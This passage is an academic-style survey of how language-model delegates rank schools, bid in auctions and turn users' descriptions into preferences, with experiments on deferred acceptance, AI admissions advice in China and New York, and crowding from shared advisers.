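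With four schools, any false list has a ranking error of at least one-sixth, or 16.7%, which is the error from swapping one neighbouring pair. An average error of 4.2% therefore means that at most about a quarter of the lists were false. The share would be only 4.2% if every false list reversed the true ranking. The truth-telling rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 96%, which makes it hard to compare with the 95% that Hoshino and colleagues found in their two hardest markets.

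| Text | Average ranking error | False lists, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary description of DA | 4.2% | 25% |
| Possible outcomes laid out | 1.7% | 10% |
| Rejections only redirect | 0.2% | 1% |
| Look one step ahead | 7.8% | 47% |
| Look two steps ahead | 5.1% | 31% |
| Think about what others will do | 5.1% | 31% |
| Think about what others expect you to do | 9.1% | 55% |

The text that laid out the outcomes described DA as a path down the student's own list, on which she proposes to her first choice, then to her second if the first rejects her, and so on. All four models improved. The most effective text was shorter and said that rejections "only redirect, never eliminate" and that a ranking affects the order in which schools consider a student, but not whether they consider her. This is the main difference between DA and immediate acceptance.

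This result is a reason to be less pessimistic about explanations than Ashlagi and Gonczarowski are. Their theorem rules out a procedure that makes truthful reporting obviously safe in their sense, but a delegate that reads an accurate statement that truthful reporting is safe does not have to derive this from the procedure. It may be accepting the statement without understanding why it is true, as people often do with advice. Testing a false statement about DA would help to distinguish acceptance from understanding, but the experiment did not include one.

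The ranking error also does not measure how much harm the false lists caused. Under these priorities, for example, students 1 and 2 always get one of the first two schools on their lists, so mistakes in the order of their last two cannot affect anyone. But swapping the first two can keep a student from getting her favourite school and set off a chain of rejections.

### Why prompts to think strategically made reports worse

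The lookahead prompt asked which school the student would propose to after a rejection and whether this should affect her ranking. It should not, but Gemma's error rose from 2.6% to 12.7% and GPT-4o's from 1.0% to 4.8%, while the other two models' errors hardly changed. Gemma's error was higher still, at 14.3%, when its delegates were asked what others expected them to do. Gemini was the exception and improved slightly under both prompts about other students. With about 50 markets per model, differences as small as that between 4.2% and 5.1% deserve little weight, but the largest increases are harder to dismiss.

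Such prompts should make no difference to a participant who understands the rules of DA, since level-*k* reasoning then leads to a truthful report at every level. The extra errors therefore suggest that the delegates did not fully understand the rules. Zhu and colleagues think the prompts started the models on strategic reasoning that they could not finish. A model that considers the possibility of rejection by a popular school must also work out that rejection doesn't hurt the student's chances at other schools. If its reasoning stops before that step, the risk of rejection looks like a reason to rank the school lower.

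The wording may also have raised the error. Asking whether something should change a ranking hints that it should, and a model may follow the hint without strategic reasoning. The one-step prompt's description of DA could also have raised the error, because it was shorter than the full description it replaced and did not explain how schools choose between applicants.

One of the auction experiments supports the idea that unresolved questions are the problem. A prompt that invited bidders to predict their rivals' bids made bidding worse. Another prompt also mentioned rivals, but said that all bidders were rational and asked whether there was a strategy they would all converge on. That prompt improved bidding, and the models wrote less about their rivals. Both effects on bids are tentative, because neither was statistically significant in a stricter test across the four models.

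Instructions about personality were more harmful than any of the strategic prompts. When Zhu and colleagues told the delegates to be risk-averse, the ranking error rose to about 18.8%, or more than one swapped pair per list on average. Even a cautious user gains nothing from a misranked list under DA, because a true list is best for her whatever her attitude to risk. A provider that passes on a user's general instruction to "play it safe" could therefore harm her even if its information about her preferences stays the same.

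### Better choices without better explanations

Auctions allow a cleaner test of OSP because the sealed and ascending formats both produce a dollar amount that researchers can compare with the item's value. Values in the experiment ranged from $0 to $49. Gemma's sealed bids were $5.30 too low on average, but the prices at which it dropped out of the ascending auction were only $0.30 too low. GPT-4o's average shortfall fell from $3.30 to $0.50, and the other two models also improved. OSP formats can help language models as well as people, even though the matching experiment could not show it.

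The auctions also show how far a model's stated reasons are evidence of understanding. Each bidder wrote a short plan before bidding, and Zhu and colleagues searched the plans for the language each prompt was meant to encourage. The table shows the average distance between bids and values and the share of plans that contained this language.

| Prompt | Average error in bids | Plans with the relevant language |
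|---|---|---|
| A bid decides whether you win, not what you pay | $3.20 → $1.95 | 0% → 0% |
| Possible outcomes laid out | $3.20 → $1.29 | 33.0% → 32.7% |
| Consider the worst case for each bid | $3.24 → $3.07 | 2% → 43% |
| Think about what others will bid | $3.16 → $3.93 | 28% → 43% |

The first two prompts improved the bids but not the explanations. None of the 600 plans written after the first prompt repeated its point about safety. After the worst-case prompt, many more plans discussed the worst case, but the bids did not detectably improve. The two improvements in bids are statistically significant when tested as the main comparisons, but narrowly miss the usual threshold after a correction for all twenty prompts in the study.

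When a plan named an amount, the model's bid almost always matched it, but the plans often suited a different auction. The most common plan was to bid a little below the item's value to keep a profit, which makes sense when the winner pays its own bid but not when it pays the second-highest. GPT-4o bid between 82% and 88% of the value on average, whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid. It seems to have learned one way to bid and applied it regardless of the payment rule.

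A user could therefore learn her delegate's planned submission from its explanation, but a sensible-sounding explanation would be weak evidence that the submission is right. This inference rests on evidence from auctions, because Zhu and colleagues did not analyse the explanations their delegates gave under DA.

### Newer models and the wrong auction

Newer models bid almost exactly truthfully. For GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average error under the ordinary rules was $0.03, so helpful prompts had almost no error left to reduce. A language model that judged the plans also found that 45% of them gave a reason why truthful bidding was safe, compared with 2.7% of the older models' plans.

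But one accurate rewording caused large errors. It told bidders that the highest bid by anyone else set their "price to win", and that they would pay this price if they bid more. The rules had not changed, but the phrase "second-highest bid" was gone. Claude Sonnet 5 went from exact truthfulness to an average error of $8.70. In 145 plans, mostly under this wording, it correctly derived the equilibrium of a *first-price* auction, which is to bid

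$$\frac{n-1}{n}\,v$$

with $n$ bidders and a value of $v$. With three bidders, that is two-thirds of the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while the two GPT-5 models were unaffected.

Claude had probably relied on the familiar phrase to identify the auction, and without it retrieved the solution to a better-known problem. Its mathematics was correct, so a user who checked only the derivation would find the mistake hard to spot. The rewording uses the same idea as the menu description that improved people's understanding of DA in Gonczarowski and colleagues' experiment, so a text that helps people can lead a model to a wrong answer.

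None of this evidence on newer models comes from matching, so it does not establish that these models would report truthfully under DA, or that a menu description of DA would mislead them. A district that wanted to change its instructions would have to test the new wording on the delegates that families use.

### Do human experiments predict which formats suit models?

If the same formats were difficult for models and people, designers could use decades of human experiments to choose formats for delegates. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared five models with people in seven auction settings. The study had to reconstruct the human bids from published summary statistics, so it relied on the order of difficulty rather than exact amounts.

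Three of the models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash) resembled people in some of these orderings. They strayed further from the theoretical bid in first-price auctions than in second-price ones, and did better with an ascending clock than with sealed bids wherever there were enough data. But the models' errors differed from people's in size and often in direction. People tend to bid too much in second-price auctions, while most of the models that erred bid too little.

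The similarity disappeared at both ends of the ability range. GPT-5-mini played almost perfectly in the settings where it could be compared, so it made too few errors to rank. Llama-3-8B, a small model, made large errors in roughly the reverse order. Human experiments may therefore be most informative about mid-ability models, which developers are replacing. Even for those models, the orderings found in auctions need not hold in matching. Cerrone and colleagues found that people were more truthful under EADA than under DA, while Hoshino and colleagues found the opposite for models.

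### Checking a list one swap at a time

OSP is an imperfect guide to what is easy. Li points out that if White can force a win from some position in chess, the winning strategy is obviously dominant, because its worst result is a win. Finding it can still be very hard. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, adds the example of Sudoku, which meets an even stricter version of OSP because there are no other players to think about. (This is not the Zhang of the level-*k* models.)

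Zhang proposes a different test of simplicity, based on whether a participant can reach the best strategy through a series of small changes, each an improvement. In a ranking, a small change is a swap of two neighbouring schools. Deferred acceptance passes this test if every such swap could matter under some set of reports by the other participants.

Strategy-proofness implies that moving a preferred school above its neighbour on the list can never give the applicant a worse school. Suppose two lists differ only in the order of adjacent schools $s$ and $t$, but lead to different schools. An applicant whose true ranking is one of these lists must prefer the school that list gets her, since otherwise she would gain by submitting the other. Applicants with these two rankings therefore disagree about which of the two resulting schools is better. They disagree only about the order of $s$ and $t$,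 so the list with $s$ first must lead to $s$ and the other to $t$.

In the original market, Ana's true ranking is A, B, C. When the other reports are true, her harmful report B, C, A gets her C. Swapping the last two schools gives B, A, C, which gets her A. Swapping the first two then gives her true list, which also gets her A. Neither swap could have made her worse off, whatever Ben and Cy had submitted. Correcting only some of a delegate's mistakes in this way therefore never harms its user, although it can change other applicants' places.

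Zhang predicts that formats that draw attention to such comparisons will help people, even if the formats are not OSP. In one auction experiment, people submitted sealed bids and then watched a rising clock determine the result. This closed about half of the gap in accuracy between sealed bidding and an ascending auction in which bidders could see their rivals leave, although practice with feedback could also explain the gain. In another experiment, people picked one item at a time from a menu instead of submitting a list. Truth-telling under TTC rose from 35% to 55% with one kind of priorities and from 56% to 67% with another. Under serial dictatorship it rose from 72% to 75%, which was not statistically significant. An OSP version of serial dictatorship reached 98%, so OSP seems to have a benefit beyond that of the menu format.

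The theory suggests one possible interpretation of the language model results. The sentence about rejections settles how to order two neighbouring schools on a list, because it implies that ranking A ahead of B does not hurt the user's chances at B if A rejects them. With the lookahead prompt, the model has to work out much the same point itself. But Zhang's evidence comes from people, and Zhu and colleagues did not design their prompts to test this theory. A more direct test would have the delegate draft a list and then check each neighbouring pair against the user's preferences, repeating the check after every swap. A draft of twelve schools has only eleven neighbouring pairs. The delegate would need to know which school in each pair the user prefers, but it would not need to predict anyone else's report.

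## Experiments on turning a user's words into a ranking

In most experiments so far, researchers gave the delegate an exact ranking, but a family is more likely to give it a few sentences.

Suppose Ana's true ranking is A, B, C, but her delegate reads her description as B, C, A and submits that. Submitting this list was a strategic mistake in the earlier example, and the result is the same here. Ana gets C, Ben gets A and Cy gets B. This matching is stable under the reported rankings but not under Ana's true one. The delegate was truthful in the only sense available to it, because it submitted the preferences it believed she had. Such honest but mistaken delegates are realistic, given how often the delegates in the experiment by Hoshino and colleagues reported truthfully.

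Only some misreadings can make a matching unstable. Suppose DA sends an applicant to school $t$. She can form a blocking pair with another school $s$ only if she truly prefers $s$ to $t$ and her report puts $s$ below $t$ or leaves it out. Otherwise the pair would also block the matching under the reports, which DA rules out. Errors among the schools she likes less than $t$ therefore don't affect stability if the report also puts them below $t$. A user whose report is true cannot be in a blocking pair.

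*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues) distinguishes two sources of such errors. The user may be unable to state her preferences fully or consistently, or the delegate may misinterpret what she states. Ana may have forgotten to mention that her friends are going to A, or the delegate may have given too little weight to her mention of it.

### Describing tastes to a friend

*AI Agents Can Enable Superior Market Designs* (Rusak, Manning and Horton, 2025) tested both steps together on 781 workers from Prolific, a website where people do paid research tasks. The workers first wrote a short paragraph advising a friend who would pick tasks for them, and said what to avoid. They then ranked 50 realistic tasks, such as a 35-minute navigation exercise for $7.50. They earned a bonus for advice that fitted their ranking.

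Many descriptions contained firm rules as well as tastes. One worker refused anything that needed a webcam, and another avoided tasks about animals after seeing upsetting material without warning. Unlike a ranking of 50 particular tasks, such rules also apply to tasks the worker has never seen. But the second worker also described themselves as "not too picky", which leaves most of the ranking undetermined.

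A language model turned each description into a utility between 0 and 1 for every task. It compared getting the task for certain with a gamble that gives the worker's favourite task with probability $p$ and their least favourite otherwise. The task's utility is the $p$ at which the model estimates the worker would find the two equally good. For example, a memory test gets 0.7 if the model estimates that the worker would give it up only for a gamble with a better than 70% chance of their favourite task.

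Rusak and colleagues gave the model each worker's favourite task, taken from the worker's own ranking, as well as the worker's words. They measured accuracy on the other 49 tasks by counting the pairs that the worker and the model put in opposite orders. Those tasks form 1,176 pairs, and two unrelated rankings would disagree on half of them, or 588, on average. The model's rankings were generally much closer to the workers' than random rankings were, though far from identical.

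However, a model could beat random order without reading the worker's description, because most people probably prefer well-paid tasks to badly paid ones. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* shows that general knowledge can predict people's choices well. GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans chose between pairs of life stories, and the model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did. A stricter test would give the model one worker's paragraph and compare its ranking with a different worker's list. Only the improvement over that mismatched pair would show what the worker's own words contributed.

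### Rankings that people leave unfinished

The workers' lists were also a poor ground truth for their preferences. The website showed the 50 tasks in a random order and let workers drag as many as they liked to new positions. They mostly moved their favourites to the top, sometimes moved a few tasks to the bottom, and left much of the middle in random order.

Rusak and colleagues measured this by calculating the fewest moves that could turn each worker's starting list into the final one. The starting order was random, so sorting it fully to match a worker's tastes should take about 39 moves on average. The workers' final lists were only about 19 moves away. For around 90% of workers, the distance was below 34 moves, the lowest figure in 1,000 random trials.

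Unfinished lists make any delegate look worse than it is. Suppose a worker carefully ranks her top ten tasks and leaves the other 40 in random order. About half of the 780 pairs among those 40 will be in the wrong order. Even a delegate that knew her tastes perfectly would then seem to get about 390 of the 1,176 pairs wrong, or a third.

The model agreed more with workers who put more effort into ranking. The correlation between the number of moves and the number of disagreements was −0.38, and the correlation for time spent ranking was similar. Rusak and colleagues infer that the accuracy measure probably understates the model's performance. That is plausible, but people who sort carefully may also write better descriptions, so the model might still do badly for people who do neither carefully.

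In a companion study with higher stakes, teams of MBA students used the same website to rank 31 companies for a semester-long project. They had days to decide, and student-proposing DA used their lists to assign the projects. The teams still left their lists partly unsorted, though less so than the Prolific workers. A language model inferred the companies' rankings from company and student profiles. The matching was therefore stable only relative to these inferred rankings and the students' partly random lists.

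In an uncrowded market, the part of the list that people barely sorted matters little for most of them. When Rusak and colleagues ran random serial dictatorship on random groups of 50 workers, about 90% of assignments came from the top 15 places on the worker's list. People who lose their favourites to competitors get assignments from the part they barely sorted, and an inferred ranking could be better for them than their own.

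### Choosing between finished assignments

To get a cleaner measure of the workers' preferences, Rusak and colleagues invited them back two days later, and 704 returned. Each worker saw up to three tasks, in random order and without labels, and picked the best. Choosing among so few takes little effort, which avoids most of the fatigue that spoiled the long lists.

The tasks came from simulated markets of 50 people. Some workers were in a *congested* market, with the 49 others whose rankings were most like theirs. The rest were in an *uncongested* one, with the 49 whose rankings were most different. Each market used three mechanisms:

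- **Random serial dictatorship**, using the workers' own rankings.
- **A single application**, in which each worker had named one task during the first session. If several workers named the same task, a lottery gave it to one and the others got nothing.
- **The Hylland-Zeckhauser mechanism**, using the model's utilities. It gives everyone an equal budget of artificial money to spend on chances of getting each task, and adjusts the prices until demand matches supply.

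The Hylland-Zeckhauser mechanism can use the strength of a person's preferences, which a ranking leaves out. Someone who likes her second-choice task almost as much as her first can spend her budget on the cheaper second choice and leave the popular one to others. Almost nobody could write down 50 utilities by hand, so Rusak and colleagues see language models as a way to make such mechanisms practical.

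In uncongested markets, about 45% of workers picked the task from the single application, about 35% picked the one from serial dictatorship, and the fewest picked the one based on the model's utilities. In congested markets, the model-based task's share rose substantially and the single application's fell to around 30%, but the most workers picked the task from serial dictatorship. The difference between the two kinds of market was statistically significant. Rusak and colleagues conclude in their abstract that people prefer the model-generated matches when congestion is high. But the most popular assignments still came from people's own rankings, so the results support only the weaker claim that model-generated matches become more competitive.

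We also can't tell from the choices how well the model read the workers' descriptions, because the source of the preferences and the mechanism changed together. A worker who picked the Hylland-Zeckhauser task may have benefited from the model's reading of her description, from the mechanism's use of utilities, or from both. Running serial dictatorship twice with the same lottery order, once on people's own rankings and once on the model's, would isolate the effect of the model's reading. The comparison also favored the single application, because a worker it left with nothing could still choose between the other two tasks.

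The simulated welfare results are also partly circular. In congested markets, the Hylland-Zeckhauser mechanism produced higher welfare than the alternatives, but the simulations measured welfare with the same utilities that the mechanism had used. Even if the model's utilities had been wrong for every worker, the mechanism would still have scored well. Rusak and colleagues reply that the model agreed strongly with workers about their top tasks, but agreement on the very top task was built in. The second session is a better answer because the workers' choices did not depend on the model's utilities, but it tested mostly attractive options. Even in congested markets, 67% of workers had a task from their own top ten among the choices, so the experiment provides less evidence about the middle of the list, where the model might help most.

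A similar question could test whether a school match is stable under applicants' true preferences. After the match, an official could show each applicant her own school and every school that has an empty seat or admitted someone it ranks below her, and ask which she likes best. If everyone picks her own school and would rather attend it than go unmatched, the matching is stable. In the example, Ana would choose between A and C, Ben between A and B, and Cy between B and C. Nobody would have to rank a long list, and Ana's answer would reveal the blocking pair that was not visible in her reported ranking.

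Rusak, Manning and Horton have since continued this work, and Manning's résumé lists a project in progress called *Taste-as-Program*. *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons*, an essay on Strange Loop Canon, describes a newer experiment by the three, probably from that project, in which people ranked between 10 and 100 options. As the list grew, people's effort levelled off and their choices became less stable, while rankings inferred from their descriptions held up better. The essay also reports that the inferred rankings had a larger advantage in congested markets.

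### Courses, auctions and simulated customers

Some preferences cannot be expressed as a ranking of single items. A student choosing courses may want two that complement each other, or refuse to take two that cover similar topics. Course Match, a mechanism that business schools use, lets students report some of these preferences, but *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment* (2025) describes its reporting language as restrictive and mentally demanding. The study replaced repeated questions to each student with a single free-text statement, which a language model used to answer the mechanism's questions. This raised the efficiency of the allocation, measured as the total value of the courses students received, by up to 20% in realistic scenarios. This measure does not capture stability.

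*Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) studied auctions in which bidders want combinations of items. Classical methods reconstruct a bidder's preferences by asking a long series of precise questions. A language model that also talked with the bidder in ordinary language reached approximately efficient outcomes with a fifth as many questions. Rusak and colleagues point out that earlier studies of this kind rely mostly on simulations or small samples, so they are better evidence of how well a delegate interprets what people say than of how well people express their preferences.

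The simulation in *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* has the same limitation but compares more ways of collecting preferences. Each simulated customer wanted a contractor and had exact weights on six qualities. A standard form captured only a few coarse priorities, while free text could convey more. Free text led to better matches, mostly because a language model extracted more from it than a rule-based program did. Follow-up questions added little, which Strange Loop Canon describes as surprising.

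Real users may benefit more from questions, because they can forget things or discover what they care about only when asked. Li, Tamkin and colleagues did not study matching, but in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* they designed a method to draw out such preferences. The model questions the user in open-ended conversation instead of waiting for a complete description.

Even a full description of a user's preferences may have little effect on the ranking a delegate produces. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) reports that models often produced very similar rankings for people with very different profiles. When the model scored the options, its ranking often followed the order in which it had seen them. A delegate with this fault could favour schools near the start of the district's alphabetical list, much as the Prolific workers left tasks where they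 first appeared. Asking for the best and worst few options worked better. But rankings from the same model at two levels of reasoning effort still had a correlation of only 0.80, so a setting the user never sees could change her list.

*From Weights to Words* (2026) uses comparisons between two options to avoid drifting scores. The model judges each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the software discards judgments that change with the order. It then finds scores $s$ that best explain the remaining results under the Bradley-Terry model, in which option $a$ beats option $b$ with probability

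$$\frac{e^{s_a}}{e^{s_a}+e^{s_b}}.$$

Twelve schools form 66 pairs, so a delegate could judge every pair in both orders with 132 short comparisons. The delegate should ask the user about the discarded pairs, because her words may not settle their order.

### Tastes, guesses and strategies

All these methods treat the user's words as a description of what she likes. But people who do not understand DA often let their chances affect their lists, as the earlier evidence from medical students and Paris applicants suggests. They may do the same when they talk to a delegate. The report B, C, A could then come from any of three conversations:

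| What Ana tells her delegate | Where the error enters | What could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| She wants good music teaching and a short journey | The description is incomplete or the delegate misreads it | More questions, or showing her the draft list |
| She loves A but would never get in, so B would be best | The delegate treats her guess about her chances as a taste | Separating what she likes from what she expects |
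| Her ranking is B, C, A | She has already moved A down for strategic reasons | Asking which school she would take if all of them offered her a place |

The last case is the hardest to detect because a ranking doesn't show the reasoning behind it. A delegate that copies the ranking will submit Ana's strategic mistake as if it were her true preference. The guess in the second case is easier to handle, and it may be relevant if the form has room for only a few schools. The delegate should still check the guess against admission data, since Ana is in fact certain of a place at A.

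The experiment by Rusak and colleagues hints that a delegate that asks "Where do you want to apply?" may well get a different answer from one that asks "What do you like?" Workers first described their tastes for a friend, with no mention of rivals. When they later had to name one task and knew that others might want it, only 23% named the task at the top of their own ranking, though 70% named one from their top ten. Rusak and colleagues see this as a response to competition, but some of the gap may instead come from careless ranking.

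No published experiment appears to separate tastes, guesses and strategies in what people tell a delegate. One that did would need to know people's true preferences while still giving them something to describe. Researchers could pay participants according to a school's features, for example $6 for a good orchestra and $1 less for every ten minutes of travel, and ask them to describe what they want without using numbers or naming schools in order. A second group could write freely, so that some participants might dictate a ranking. The experiment could then proceed as follows:

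1. Before they write, tell some participants that every school has room for everyone. Tell the others that places are scarce, and randomly give them high or low priority.
2. Have a delegate infer a ranking from each message, and have independent human readers do the same.
3. Ask each participant which school she would take if all of them offered her a place, and let the delegate revise its ranking.
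4. Run DA on the original and revised rankings, and count the blocking pairs under the preferences that the payments created.

When there is room for everyone, participants have no reason to strategize, so errors must come from the description or the reading. If human readers recover the true ranking from the description and the delegate does not, the error is in the delegate's reading. Random priority cannot change how much a participant values a school, so any extra errors in the low-priority group would come from guesses or strategy. An open mention of poor chances in a message would identify a guess, while silently moving a good school down would suggest strategy. The third step would show how many of these extra errors a single question can correct.

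Payments would make participants' true preferences clear, but the experiment would be somewhat less realistic because participants would know exactly what they wanted, which families often do not. A companion study in a real match could ask families to choose among the schools that would have admitted them. This would test the result against their own tastes without requiring a complete ranking.

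## AI advice in real admissions and the effect of shared advisers

Outside the laboratory, AI advice on rankings is probably most widespread in China, where students submit an ordered list of university programs after the *gaokao*, the national college entrance exam. According to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026), 12.9 million people registered for the exam in 2026, and more than 10 million used Baidu's application assistant on a single day in June 2025.

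*AI plays growing role in college applications after gaokao* (Zhang, 2026, *Global Times*) lists free services from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance, and a public one from the Ministry of Education. It also repeats a market-research forecast of over 92 million users in 2026. That is about seven users for every candidate, so the forecast presumably includes many relatives or counts people once for each tool they use.

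*Large Language Models for Assisting American College Applications* (Liu, You and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that helps students fill in application forms. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (Chiang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the personalized recommendations that New York City has tried for its high school match.

| System | What it uses | What it gives the user | Published admission results |
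|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen agent | Interests, favourite universities and cities, learned in conversation | A report, a calendar and answers to questions | None found |
| Education Ministry's "Sunshine" system | Exam subjects and rank | Recommended programs | None found |
| Baidu, Quark and Douyin assistants | Score, provincial rank, subjects and preferences | Recommended universities and majors | None found |
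| EZCollegeApp (United States) | Application forms and official admissions documents | Suggested answers beside each field | None found |
| New York City's recommendation emails | Middle school, home address and predicted chances | A list of nearby high-performing programs | Randomized trial |

None of these systems is known to submit a ranking for its user, so they are advisers rather than delegates. However, a family that copies a generated list unchanged gives the software as much influence as a delegate would have. No published study appears to measure how often families do this or whether AI advice has improved their results. The same gap exists for medical residency matches.

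The Chinese tools receive exact information about a student's rank but much less precise information about her preferences. One student told Xinhua that AI matches scores to past results without understanding her personality or her family's plans. She planned to use AI for research but to trust teachers and parents if they disagreed with it.

### China's parallel mechanism

*From Score-Driven to Value-Sharing* (2024) describes how China processes the lists. A computer takes students in order of exam score and gives each one the highest-ranked program on her list that still has a place. This is a serial dictatorship in score order, except that a student who has listed only full programs gets no place. *Effective Predictions of Gaokao Admission Scores for College Applications in Mainland China* (2018) contrasts this "scores first" rule with an older "preference first" rule, which works like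 immediate acceptance.

Chen and Kesten (2017), in *Chinese College Admissions and School Choice Reforms*, describe a family of mechanisms that includes both DA and immediate acceptance. Each mechanism divides students' lists into bands of choices. Colleges hold students provisionally within a band, as in DA, and the places become final at the end of the band, as in immediate acceptance.

Suppose every college ranks Ana first, Ben second and Cy third by exam score, and the students' true preferences are the original ones. With one choice per band, Ana takes A and Cy takes B permanently, so Ben gets C. With two, Ben can still apply to B and displace Cy, who moves to C. This is the DA matching. But even with longer bands, a student who misses every college in her first band can still lose a place at a later choice to a lower-scoring student who listed that college earlier.

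If one band covers the whole list, the mechanism is deferred acceptance (DA) with a limit on how many programs a student can list, so her only strategic choice is which programs to include. Advice about her chances is valuable because the cutoffs become public only after students submit their lists.

Chances of admission to similar programs also tend to rise and fall together. Suppose a student has a 50% chance at each of three programs. The probability that at least one admits her is $1 - 0.5^3 = 87.5\%$ if the chances are independent, but only 50% if one shift in demand decides all three. Che and colleagues note that standard methods for choosing a list fail when applicants take such correlations into account. They credit Ali and Shorrer (2025) with an efficient solution for students who apply before learning a common score. Chinese students know their scores but not the cutoffs, so a good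 adviser faces a similar problem.

### Accurate chances without tastes

In *Decision and Support Mechanisms under Platform Information Overload*, Dai and Liu (2026) simulated how advice about admission chances might affect applicants' choices. Language models played 90 applicants with family backgrounds from a national survey, and each listed eight programs from a real provincial market. The applicants revised their lists after hearing from a simulated parent and teacher, again after reading 20 online items about admissions, and again after advice from a simulated mentor who knew only their score, their rank and the programs' past admission ranks.

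The online items hardly changed the quality of the lists. The mentor's short speech raised the admission rate from 90% to 99%, and from 80% to 97% among applicants from poorer families. However, the share of reachable choices that included a major the applicant wanted fell from 79% to 59%. All eight newly admitted applicants were admitted to programs without a major they wanted. Among the poorer applicants, average tuition at the programs that admitted them rose from 6,111 to 7,903 yuan a year.

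The mentor had good information about admission chances but none about what the applicants wanted or could afford. A tool that receives only an applicant's subjects and rank lacks the same information, and a high admission rate would hide this problem. The results come from one run with simulated applicants, so the size of these effects in real families is unknown.

Dai and Liu cite a field experiment in Chile by Larroucau and colleagues, in which personalized information about admission chances raised the probability of a place by 44% among previously unmatched students. Chile then extended the policy nationwide. The information did not require a language model, so the experiment is better evidence for the value of good forecasts than for that of chatbots.

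### When every delegate makes the same mistake

Suppose that in the original market under DA, one provider's delegates put A last for everyone because A is popular. All three reports are then B, C, A, which is Cy's true ranking. B keeps Ben, C keeps Cy, and Ana goes to A. Everyone gets the same school as with true reports, although two of the three lists are badly wrong.

If C's priorities were instead Ana, Cy, Ben, true reports would still assign Ana to A, Ben to B and Cy to C. With the shared mistake, B again keeps Ben, but C keeps Ana and rejects Cy, who ends up at A. Ana and Cy each get their last choice, and both would gain by swapping. Ana and Ben each form a blocking pair with A, because both prefer A to their assignment and outrank Cy there.

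The truth-telling rate and the ranking error are the same in both cases. When all the reports are identical, they don't show how tastes differ, so the priorities alone determine the DA match. B takes its highest-ranked applicant, C takes its highest-ranked applicant among the rest, and A gets whoever is left. This happened to suit the applicants in the original market.

A shared mistake can also hurt people whose own reports are true. If Ana's delegate alone had put A last under the changed priorities, Cy would have got B, his first choice. But Ben's delegate made the same mistake, so Ben went to B and displaced Cy, who then had to compete with Ana for C.

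### Crowding from accurate advice

Advice that is right for each student individually can also fail because too many students follow it. A teacher quoted in Yan's China National Radio report, *AI“一键生成”最优高考志愿？* (2026), warns that students with the same score get nearly identical suggestions, so their applications cluster and more of them miss out. Experts quoted by CNA in *After gaokao, experts warn against overreliance on AI for university applications* (2026) also expect a surge in similar applications. The regional newspaper 三湘都市报, in *扎堆用AI填志愿或致报考撞车AI填报志愿五条实用建议* (2026), advises students to leave a safety margin in their rank and to add some less popular programs. If every student left the same margin, though, the crowd would move to slightly less selective programs.

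These are warnings rather than measurements. One mother in the radio report paid for several services, and they gave her different plans. But advice that many applicants share can affect admissions. Dai and Liu cite a study by Fan and colleagues (2025) in which admission ranks for journalism shifted measurably after one influencer commented on the major.

Chiang and colleagues calculated how severe crowding could become in New York, where DA assigns students to high school programs. The city already tells applicants whether their chance of admission to a program is high, medium or low, and "high" means at least 99%. The calculation used recommendations for students at middle schools that send few students to high-performing high schools. Each recommended program was within 45 minutes of the student's home and gave her a high chance of admission.

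The simulation added recommended programs to the top of some students' real 2024–25 lists and reran the match. In the results below, one in five students who received recommendations followed one.

| Method | Students who received a recommendation | Admission rate at recommended programs | Students matched to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend every suitable program | 11,417 | 70% | 1,597 |
| Limit recommendations and spread them widely | 9,804 | 89% | 1,744 |

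Under the first method, students had a predicted admission chance of at least 99%, but only 70% were admitted. The rate was lowest, at about 52%, for students with only one suitable program, compared with 91% for those with five or more. Students with one suitable program had few alternatives, and their neighbours had received the same recommendation.

To avoid this, Chiang and colleagues limited the number of recommendations for each program:

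1. Start by recommending each program to every suitable student.
2. Simulate the match with the previous year's lists and an assumed rate of adoption.
3. Reduce the recommendations for any program that rejects too many students with high predicted chances, and repeat until no program does.
4. Distribute the remaining recommendations so that as many students as possible get at least one, then as many as possible get a second, and so on.

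A randomized trial tested the method during the 2025–26 admissions season. The city emailed recommendations to the families of 444 students, while the families of 822 others received only the usual messages. In the email group, 16.4% of students ranked a recommended program. In the comparison group, 10.5% ranked a program that the method would have recommended to them. The shares who matched to such a program were 5.6% and 3.3%, a difference that could plausibly be due to chance ($p = 0.071$). No recommended program rejected a student in the email group.

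This trial is the best available evidence that personalized advice changes lists in a real match. But with 444 students and 15 programs, it was too small to test crowding across a city. It also measured whether students got programs that the city considered good, not whether the final matching was stable under their true preferences.

Better information about admission chances may also change what applicants learn about schools. In the model in *Priority Transparency, Admission Chances, and Information Acquisition in School Choice* (2026), students who investigate sometimes discover that a less popular school suits them, which leaves more room at other schools. Some stop investigating once they know their chances, but less precise information can keep them looking. The adviser with the most exact forecasts is therefore not necessarily the best for the whole market.

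### Theories of a shared algorithm

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. Much of the theory concerns the side of the market that evaluates applicants. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models firms or colleges that all prefer better applicants but can only estimate how good each one is. Under monoculture they share the same estimate of each applicant, while under *polyculture* each makes its own. The resulting match is stable with respect to these estimates and the applicants' true preferences.

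When firms estimate applicants independently, an applicant gets an offer if the highest of her estimates clears the cutoff. If there are many firms and the errors are not too extreme, almost all the strongest applicants get at least one offer and the weakest get none. When firms share one estimate, a single bad error excludes an applicant everywhere, but anyone who clears the cutoff gets offers from every firm and can choose her favourite. This monoculture therefore selects weaker applicants but gives more of them their first choice. The same number of applicants are matched in both cases because the number of places is fixed.

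These results would apply to hospitals that used the same model to rank candidates. They do not cover delegates that misread applicants, since Peng and Garg assume applicants' own preferences are correct.

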